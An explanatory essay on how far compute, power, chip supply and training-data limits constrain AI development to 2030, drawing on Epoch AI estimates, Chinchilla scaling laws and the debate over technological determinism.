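# How far compute and data trends constrain the possible trajectories of AI development

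## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers build their systems from a few measurable inputs, chiefly computing power and data, and have been adding more of both every year. Researchers disagree about how far this growth determines the technology's future. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed the course, so that much the same inventions will arrive in much the same order whatever anyone now decides. The three write for Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and their essay ends by recruiting engineers. The Cosmos Institute's point-by-point reply argues that people have steered technology before and may be able to do so again.

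These positions are far apart, partly because "constrain" can mean several things and partly because a forecast about AI can be about anything from the size of a computer to the number of jobs in an economy.

### What it takes to train and run a model

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Its developer trains it by having it predict the next fragment of a text, then adjusting the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. Repeating this over trillions of fragments takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Compute is the computing power used to train AI systems or run them afterwards. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic.

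Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, gives a sense of the quantities. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI. Meta ran 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision Meta used, so at full speed the cluster would have got through some 10^26 operations. The run actually took 4 × 10^25, which implies that the chips worked at about 40% of their peak rate:

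compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × length of run

4 × 10^25 FLOP ≈ 16,000 × 10^15 per second × 0.4 × 6.2 million seconds

Including cooling and supporting hardware, the cluster needed 27 megawatts of power, about as much as 23,000 American households use on average. A developer with too few chips can partly compensate by using faster chips, using them more efficiently or training for longer.

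The final training run accounts for only part of the compute that AI models need. Finished models use more each time they answer a question (developers call this inference), and so does the research before the run, when staff try out variants at smaller scale. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and inference use roughly equal shares of AI's power. Final runs can take a much smaller share of a single firm's research budget. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only some $500 million went into the final runs of its released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and synthetic data, which is training material generated by models. A rival that learns which methods worked could therefore repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost.

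Spending on compute has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

### A ceiling, a likely path, a fixed outcome

A trajectory describes which AI capabilities appear, when, in what form and under whose control. The feasible set is all the trajectories that physical, economic and technical limits allow up to a given date. Saying that compute or data "constrains" AI may mean that limits cap how advanced AI can become by that date, that most of the probability lies in a small part of the feasible set, or that every trajectory in the set leads to the same outcome.

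Epoch AI's 2024 study estimates an upper limit of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP for the largest single training run that anyone could carry out by 2030. That is ten thousand times its figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Whether anyone would attempt such a run depended on firms' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, which Epoch AI largely left aside. The limit itself also depends partly on choices. Epoch AI expected electric power to run short before anything else, but a buyer willing to pay for new power stations and plan three to five years ahead could get significantly more of it. What is feasible in 2030 therefore depends partly on what people order by about 2027.

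A claim about the likely path is stronger than a claim about what is possible, because it also depends on what people will do within the limits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, recommends extrapolating recent growth unless there is an obvious reason not to. On that basis, the largest models of 2030 would have about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. The projection assumes that investment keeps growing. According to the study, a turn in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, or the automation of research itself could break the trend. In May 2026 Epoch AI cautioned that the whole build-out of computing capacity would have to speed up for scaling to continue. With capital spending on AI already approaching $1 trillion a year, that would take dramatic economic changes.

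Barnett and colleagues claim that the outcome is fixed. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but cannot keep it from the valley floor. On their account, bans might delay the full automation of work but would not prevent it. They predict an end state without dating it. A ceiling for 2030 only limits what is possible by then, so evidence for either claim does little to support the other. A count of chip factories can help establish how large a model could be in 2030, but not whether every society ends up building the same thing. That question belongs to an older debate about technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic.

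A ceiling on compute limits how large a training run can be, but a developer can choose a smaller one, as OpenAI appears to have done in 2025. It had already trained GPT-4.5, so it could evidently manage a run of that size. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, the later and more capable model, very likely took less compute. Pre-training on a large body of text used to take about a hundred times as much compute as post-training, in which developers refine the model, for instance by having it practise on problems. From around September 2024, new methods made extra post-training so effective that developers could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needed $20 million and $2 million.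 OpenAI made its final training run smaller while its total spending on research compute rose, on projected figures, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Someone who knew at the start of 2025 exactly how large a training run OpenAI could afford would probably still have guessed wrong about GPT-5. The other camp can fairly reply that competition may have narrowed the possible trajectories where compute did not. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choice not to post-train a larger model largely to market pressure, since Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and doing so would have taken too much time or too many experiments. But this reply is a claim about incentives, and it needs separate evidence.

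### From inputs to effects

Most people care about compute and data only for what they lead to. Compute and data have to produce a capability, firms have to use it, and that use has to spread far enough to alter an economy or a balance of power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, distinguishes stages in this process. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

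Sarma and colleagues distinguish capability, deployment and transformation. A capability exists as soon as one system has it, probably inside the company that built it and perhaps before any test could prove it. Deployment comes when firms have built the capability into widely used products or workflows. Transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. They also considered a stage for inputs, such as a training compute threshold, but kept it only as a supplementary rule of thumb for policy, because a given level of input does not uniquely determine capability and firms can game a threshold. Inputs have to be the first stage here, because the question is how far they constrain AI development, and their link to capability is itself disputed.

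Even a tight link between inputs and capabilities would not tell us when a given capability will arrive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, assumes that general capabilities will not make large jumps while compute and research effort rise gradually. It sets no limit on how fast progress could be in calendar time, because AI systems that automate research could make those inputs rise faster. Revenue from deployed systems also feeds back into the inputs, since it helps to justify the next round of chips. Epoch AI put the growth in leading laboratories' revenue at about threefold a year in 2025.

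Further along the chain, the limits are regulatory. Epoch AI points out that any drug that wins approval through clinical trials by 2030 was already in development in 2025. Under present rules, AI is therefore unlikely to yield approved products by then, even if it contributes a great deal to the research. This constraint is tight, but legislators could loosen it.

Delays like this explain how two forecasts with dates decades apart can both be right. Sarma and colleagues mainly use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. In their example, a researcher expects AGI by 2030 and an economist expects no major effect on labour until 2045. The researcher is predicting when a capability will exist, while the economist is predicting when it will transform labour. A gap of fifteen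 years would be short by the standard of electricity, which raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI may well move faster, since cloud services can deliver software almost at once and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own adoption. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, although the number of people who have tried a product is weak evidence of how much it has changed their work.

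Surveys show an even wider spread. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance of machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues interpret the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. I would not use the 69-year gap to measure the delay between capability and deployment, because they also report that framing the same definition differently shifts the answers by ten to fifteen years. Differing definitions also explain only part of the disagreement. When two people give dates decades apart for the same stage, at least one of them is wrong, and the RAND review finds that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data reach very different conclusions about timelines.

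### What would count as a strong forecast

A strong forecast has a date, is narrow enough to turn out wrong, and beats a simple baseline on later data. The claim that full automation is inevitable is not a strong forecast, even if it is true, because it has no date. Barnett and colleagues treat human cloning similarly. Nobody has developed it, but they answer that a single generation is too short a time to tell. That may be right, but a prediction that can always be given more time cannot be tested.

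Epoch AI's forecast of a thousandfold increase in compute by 2030 is much easier to check. Growth of four times a year multiplies compute by about 1,000 over five years, while three times a year gives about 240 and five times a year about 3,100. Allowing for any rate between three and five therefore gives a thirteenfold range, which is not very narrow. The forecast is also conditional, meaning that it applies only if a stated condition holds, in this case that investment keeps growing. If investors withdrew, that would not show that the reasoning about compute was wrong. Predicting what will actually happen requires forecasting investment too.

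The usual baseline for judging a forecast is a straight extension of the past trend. An elaborate model of chips, investors and policy counts as an improvement only if it comes closer to the later data. Few forecasts about AGI can be checked this way yet. Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods against, and experts have no track record on AGI itself. Most of the usable tests concern nearer-term quantities such as compute, cost and scores on standard tasks, and the scoring methods have their own difficulties.

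Those who think that trends leave little room for different trajectories need forecasts, made in advance, that came close on capability and then on deployment and its effects. A smooth curve for compute is not enough. They also need to show that the decisions of firms and governments changed the result by less than the forecast's margin of error, or that the trend soon recovered. Sarma and colleagues suggest observations that would help, including whether models from training runs of $10 billion or more can handle kinds of task they have not seen before, how deeply AI tools become part of economic activity, and how much AI research the systems do themselves.

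People who argue that the future is open also have a burden of proof. They have to identify an alternative that was feasible at the time and show that taking it changed, or would have changed, which capabilities appeared, when, or in whose hands. Pointing to a decision isn't enough, because a different decision might have led to the same place a few months later. How large the change must be depends on who is asking. A six-month delay hardly matters for a forecast about 2050, but it can matter a great deal to a government that has to pass a law next year.

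## How much computing power can be built

The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers a wider set of notable models, puts the growth at 4.1 times a year since 2010 and attributes it mainly to larger machines. Whether such growth can last depends on its sources, because some will run out while others only need more money to continue.

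### Money, prices and time

The sum for Llama 3.1 started from a number of chips. Starting from the value of those chips separates what a developer decides from what chip designers achieve:

compute = value of the chips × peak speed per dollar × share of peak achieved × length of run

Epoch AI put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in 2024. At that price, Meta's 16,000 chips were worth about $480 million, and each dollar bought about 33 billion operations a second. Meta could use the chips for other work after the training run, so the run used up only part of their value, but a developer has to obtain about $480 million worth of hardware all at once.

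A firm's spending depends on its cash, its investors and what it expects to earn, while the speed it gets per dollar depends on the companies that design and make the chips. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips had bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, as buyers moved to each new generation. Less precise arithmetic also increases speed per dollar. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, though a developer can make that switch only once.

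Longer training runs offer the least room for growth in compute. Runs for notable models have lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010, but a developer that trains for too long misses better methods developed in the meantime. Epoch AI therefore thought runs of more than a year unlikely. Extending Llama's 72-day run to a full year would multiply its compute by five, and this source of growth would then be exhausted.

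The computing power used in a single training run has grown fivefold a year. Improvements in chip performance per dollar account for a factor of 1.49 and longer runs for a factor of 1.2, which leaves a factor of about 2.8 a year for spending on the chips in a single run. This estimate is rough because the rates cover different periods, but it suggests that nearly two-thirds of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) has come from buying more hardware.

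### Four limits to 2030

Fourfold annual growth would bring the largest training run to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, which is also the ceiling Epoch AI estimated in August 2024. To check whether supply would allow a run that large, Epoch AI examined electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the delays that build up when one calculation has to wait for another). For power and chips, it estimated the total supply in 2030 and the share one developer could gather for a single run, then converted that share into FLOP.

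A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama's but only about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW) compared with Llama's 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030 and 8-bit arithmetic to double that. It also expected runs to last three times as long, which spreads the energy over more days. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24.

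Could anyone get 6 GW? Epoch AI thought a single campus could have between 1 and 5 GW by 2030, based on companies' plans and the growth of Northern Virginia, the largest data centre hub in the United States. A developer that needs more can divide the run among several sites. To estimate how much power that would give it, Epoch AI started from the 40 GW that all American data centres could draw in 2024:

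- At 15% growth a year, capacity would reach about 90 GW by 2030.
- Uses other than AI would take some 60 GW of this, leaving 30 GW.
- The best-supplied company might have a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share into one training run, which comes to about 8 GW.

Varying these assumptions gave a range of 2 to 45 GW, enough for runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

Delivering electricity to data centers can take longer than building the plants to generate it. Developers could build gas or solar plants in under two years, and Epoch AI estimated that powering the chips would add around 40% to their cost by 2030. But a new transmission line typically takes about ten years, a grid connection about five, and a large transformer up to two. Epoch AI was unsure how much an aggressive buyer could shorten these delays, so it assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities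 and independent analysts forecast.

Epoch AI measured chip supply in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a given set of chips in speed. The 2030 run would need almost 20 million. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. It assumed that one developer might hold 10% to 40% of the chips and use about 80% of its share for training. In the median projection, that developer could assemble about 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The full range was 20 million to 400 million.

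Production of these chips was limited by packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Silicon was not scarce, since the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would have used only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors. If TSMC used all its advanced production capacity for AI chips, and packaging and memory kept up, the limit would rise about tenfold or somewhat less.

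Latency matters because training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips work through a batch of text, calculate how the model should change, and combine their results before starting on the next batch. More chips can share a batch, but they cannot begin a step before the previous one has finished. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, each extra piece of text in a batch improves the model less.

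Epoch AI considered a pessimistic case in which an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connects data centres across the United States. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each training step needs two circuits, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million steps. With 60 million tokens (text fragments) in each batch, the model would see about 10^16 tokens. That corresponds to a run of roughly 6 × 10^31 FLOP if the developer enlarges the model and its training data in proportion. The links must also carry a lot of data. With a single 2024 switch, each circuit would take about five seconds, which would limit the run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP, but a developer can install many switches at modest cost compared with the chips. Epoch AI based its overall latency limit, between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, on the delays inside modern clusters.

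| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | How much the local grid or an adjoining power plant can supply |
| Power, several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | Grid connections, and the developer's share of capacity |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | Packaging and high-bandwidth memory |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Usable text, images, video and audio |
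| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Steps that have to follow one another |

The low ends of the ranges for power, chips and data are all below the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI judged feasible, so its conclusion holds only if supply is well above the pessimistic cases. At the low end of the power range for training across several sites, the largest run would be ten times smaller, a delay of about 20 months if compute grows fourfold a year. As long as growth stays fast, a large error in the ceiling can therefore mean a fairly small error in when a run of a given size becomes possible.

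### The forecast so far

It is too early to score a forecast about 2030, but its assumptions about the intervening years can be checked. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found no limit that would stop the trend before the end of the decade. It estimated that the hardware for one of the largest training runs would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of American GDP in 2025. Because *AI in 2030* comes from the same organisation and uses similar methods, later measurements matter more.

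Power has grown at least as fast as the 2024 study's central path. On that path, the power of American AI data centres grows by 47% a year, from about 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. The chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in early 2026, would draw more than 10 GW worldwide, excluding cooling and other equipment. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If power is distributed in the same way, the American chips would need more than 7 GW. The comparison is rough because some of these chips may not yet have been installed in data centres.

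Individual sites have also reached the sizes Epoch AI expected for 2030. A campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle had about 1.1 GW of power capacity by spring 2026, just inside the expected range. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Computing capacity at the largest site has risen faster still, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The record rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI fitted a growth rate of 3.3 times a year to this series, which has only ten observations. When it simulated the errors in its estimates, the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1.

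The computing power of the largest site also grows unevenly. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee to become the largest, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and no meaningfully larger site to open until the second half of 2027. It expected Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million at the start of 2028. If the largest site's capacity then grew only 2.3-fold a year, it would reach the 20 million needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by early 2030. However, planned sites often open late, and owners don't necessarily use a whole site for one training run. Developers could instead connect several campuses, but this is still uncommon.

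Hardware prices roughly agree with the *AI in 2030* estimate too. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for some 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each, so 20 million would cost $1 trillion at that price. Four more years of 49% annual improvement in performance per dollar would reduce this to about $200 billion. The real figure would probably be higher, because buildings and power equipment do not get cheaper as quickly as computation.

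The 2024 study was right about the bottleneck in chip production, at least for 2025. According to a short March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processor silicon, limited AI chip production that year.

### Chips sold, chips installed and the largest run

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page of headline figures updated in November, lists growth of 2.5 times a year for new compute and 5 times a year for training compute. These figures can both be true because the first is for chips sold in each quarter and the second is for the largest training runs. The total stock of installed chips grows at a third rate.

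Growth in AI chip sales has slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived and companies rushed to respond to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The computing power sold per quarter now takes nine months to double, up from less than five in 2023. Epoch AI had previously estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, but it had fitted a single trend to both the surge and the slower period that followed.

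Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of that year.

Even at the slower rate, sales have kept up with Epoch AI's projection in *AI in 2030* that installed capacity would grow 2.3 times a year. When sales growth slows, installed capacity keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because recent shipments are still large compared with everything sold before them. Its growth rate then gradually falls to match that of sales.

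By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to some 20.2 million H100s. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the stock, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The developers of the most advanced models probably do not use most of these chips. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or some 8% of the total sold. Its share has been rising, though. Epoch AI estimates that it had only 386,000 a year earlier.

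A single training run uses much less than that. As of about spring 2026, the largest run of known size was still Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, released the model in July 2025. If all the chips sold by the end of 2025 could somehow work on one model, at 8-bit precision and 40% of their peak speed, they would do the same amount of arithmetic in about nine hours.

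Confusing these quantities can shift a forecast by years. Take a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the distance from GPT-4 to a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The time it takes is the logarithm of the increase divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

at 4 times a year: log 10,000 ÷ log 4 = 6.6 years

at 2.5 times a year: log 10,000 ÷ log 2.5 = 10.1 years

Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the faster rate gives a date of late 2029 and the slower one gives spring 2033. But the slower rate, 2.5, is for chip sales, and training runs can grow faster than the chip supply by using a larger share of it.

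A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's. If installed capacity grows 2.5 times a year, it will be about 60 times larger at the end of 2029 than in mid-2025, so the largest run's share of capacity would have to grow six to seven times. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a leading run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while under way. That share would rise to about 16%, or less if developers trained for longer. In the 2024 study's central case, a single run could use about 26% of AI power capacity, so on these figures fourfold annual growth could last until 2030 or 2031. After that, growth in training compute would have to slow to the pace of growth in chip supply, unless one company obtained a much larger share of the world's chips.

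Counting only arithmetic operations also understates how quickly some uses of AI can grow. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps, its speed depends heavily on how fast chips can fetch data from memory and exchange it with one another. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that accounts for memory and communication. By that index, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An estimate of how much work agents could do based on chip sales alone would have been too low by nearly half.

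Demand may have grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that the number of tokens customers wanted was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Such demand also affects training, because an owner that can sell all of a chip's time to customers gives up revenue when it uses the chip to train a model.

### Physical limits and decisions to spend

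Of the four limits, latency is the one set most directly by physics, since a signal in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light. But it begins to matter only at around 3 × 10^30 FLOP, fifteen times the run that Epoch AI thought feasible for 2030. If training compute grew fourfold a year, developers would reach that level about two years later, and larger batches or a different network layout might delay the constraint further.

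Power and chips are scarce largely because of what companies and governments chose to build several years earlier, so no buyer can end the shortage in a particular year by paying more. American power stations produced 477 GW on average in 2023. A 6 GW training run would need little more than 1% of that, but getting it to the right place by a given date is difficult. A developer that orders a gas plant in 2026 can expect to use it before 2030, whereas one that depends on a new transmission line probably cannot. Governments could shorten part of this wait by changing how they grant permits and connections. Chip supply has a similar lag, because new packaging plants need trained staff and equipment from many suppliers.

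So far firms have been more willing to pay for the expansion than investors expected. Forecasts of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures reported by The Next Web (2026). Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of the year, twice its earlier share.

Spending on computing power is growing faster than the cash available to pay for it. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests any, grew about 23% a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that if both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of that year. Oracle had already passed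 that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier.

A company can invest more than it takes in and still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is in use. All five companies had rising profits. But to keep increasing their spending, they have to draw on savings or outside money, and FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, new shares and large leases. In August 2026, Epoch AI examined Anthropic's expansion and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. That judgement covers the near term and is based on one company, which investors may treat more generously than others.

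If spending grows 70% a year and each dollar buys 49% more performance each year, the compute purchased should grow about 2.5 times a year, which is what Epoch AI found in chip sales. If lenders and shareholders stopped covering the gap between capital spending and operating cash flow, and capital spending could rise only as fast as cash flow, at 23% a year, the compute sold would grow about 1.8 times a year by the same rough calculation. A 10,000-fold increase at that rate would take 15 years.

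## How much training data is left

AI developers can buy more chips, but people write at about the same rate however much developers spend. The compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that the amount of text on web pages indexed by search engines grows by 0% to 10% a year. Training text could therefore run short while chips and electricity remain plentiful. How soon that happens depends on how much text larger models need.

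### Dividing compute between size and data

A developer can put extra compute into a larger model or into more text. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and its training data:

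L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

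Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so C = 6ND, where C is compute in FLOP. With C fixed, a model with 1% more parameters has to make do with about 1% less text. At the best split, the gain from the first change equals the loss from the second:

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

The optimal numbers of parameters and training tokens both grow roughly with the square root of compute, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays roughly constant.

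Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla took the same compute to train as Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the training text. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%.

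Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the formula's published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the original paper's two other methods gave about 20. The constants were off because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart and refitted the formula, which gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the new constants give about 18 tokens per parameter.

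With 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20, so C = 6D²/20 and D = √(20C/6):

2 × 10^25 FLOP calls for about 8 trillion tokens

2 × 10^29 FLOP calls for about 820 trillion tokens

At the Chinchilla scaling law's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took, needs about 8 trillion tokens. A model trained with 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, needs about 820 trillion. Ten thousand times the compute therefore needs only a hundred times the text. If the ratio follows the law's refitted exponents instead of staying at exactly 20, the larger figure falls to about 670 trillion.

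Developers no longer closely follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the finished model. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run, so developers deliberately "overtrain". Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter. Larger models tend to stay closer to the rule. The compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B implies about 16 trillion tokens, or 40 per parameter.

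Overtraining makes text run out sooner. A developer that uses five times the recommended ratio of training text to model parameters needs about 2.2 times as much text for the same compute. The move towards post-training makes text last longer.

### The stock of public text

Villalobos and colleagues, who revised their study in 2024, estimated the stock of web text from the size of Google's index. Multiplying about 250 billion pages by 7,000 bytes of text per page, then dividing by four bytes per token, gives about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which varies each of these numbers, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

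Much of this text is repetitive or badly written. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without hurting performance, then multiplies the usable amount by up to five because a model can train on the same text more than once. With middle values for both adjustments, 510 trillion tokens × 0.2 × 4 gives about 400 trillion, which matches the paper's "effective stock". A summary of the study gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. By the Chinchilla rule, 400 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and 300 trillion for about 2.7 × 10^28. If training compute grows fourfold each year, it would go from the smaller figure to the larger in about five months.

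A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would therefore need 820 trillion tokens, which is two to three times the central estimate but still inside the interval. The study's median date for using up the stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Fivefold overtraining brings the date forward by a year. The median still looks reasonable, because if the largest run grows fourfold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, it reaches 5 × 10^28 in late 2028. The date could be later, since not all of that compute will go into pre-training on text.

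In 2022, an earlier paper by the same group, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?*, wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2024, with 90% intervals that all ended before 2026. It forecast demand well. It expected training to require its entire estimated stock of about 10 trillion tokens by 2024, and Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3 that year. But it greatly underestimated the stock. Other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could do better than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that models could reuse text, which raised it another two to five times. The paper's intervals, which spanned about two years, were too narrow to allow for errors of that size.

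Estimates still differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and finds that developers are already close to using all of it. The thirtyfold gap between that figure and Epoch AI's comes at least partly from differences in what text is considered usable and whether repeated text is counted.

Running out of text would not stop progress at once, because developers could keep enlarging their models without adding text. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP on 400 trillion tokens reaches the same loss as a run with unlimited data and 9% less compute. With only 100 trillion tokens, the gap rises to 70%, a delay of about ten months if compute grows fourfold a year. But for a fixed number of tokens D, the loss can never fall below E + B/D^b, however large the model becomes. Epoch AI estimated that enlarging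 the model alone could be worth at most a hundredfold increase in compute. These calculations extrapolate far beyond the runs of up to 500 billion tokens used to fit the formula, and they leave out the cost of running such large models.

### Using the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to find out what repeated text is worth. One model made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss on unseen text was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model that had seen 178 billion different tokens once. From such comparisons they derived a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect:

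D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Training on the same text four times is worth as much as training once on 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. In practice, too many passes can do harm. The loss of some models trained for 44 passes began to rise midway through training.

If filtered web text comes to about 100 trillion tokens, a developer would need about eleven passes over it to match 820 trillion fresh tokens, and would use roughly a third more compute than with fresh text. The effective stock of 300 or 400 trillion tokens already assumes several passes, so only passes beyond those add to it. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding Python code to English text could double the effective data, even when they tested the model only on ordinary language. Developers now routinely include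 code, so most already have that benefit.

Better training methods may extract more from the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repetition, larger models, stronger safeguards against memorisation, and ensembles, in which several separately trained models pool their predictions. The combination needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline. But the experiment used 200 million tokens, whereas Llama 3 trained on 75,000 times as many. The study's scaling laws predict that the advantage would persist with larger datasets, but that is an extrapolation.

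### Images, sound and video

The internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video and perhaps as many images, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. Counting each image or second of video as 22 tokens adds roughly 400 trillion tokens, about as many as the web's text provides. But the conversion rate is largely a convention. The model Chameleon-34B turns each image into 1,024 tokens, and at that rate the images alone would come to 10 quadrillion. That is more than twenty times the text total, but a model is unlikely to learn twenty times as much from the images as from the text.

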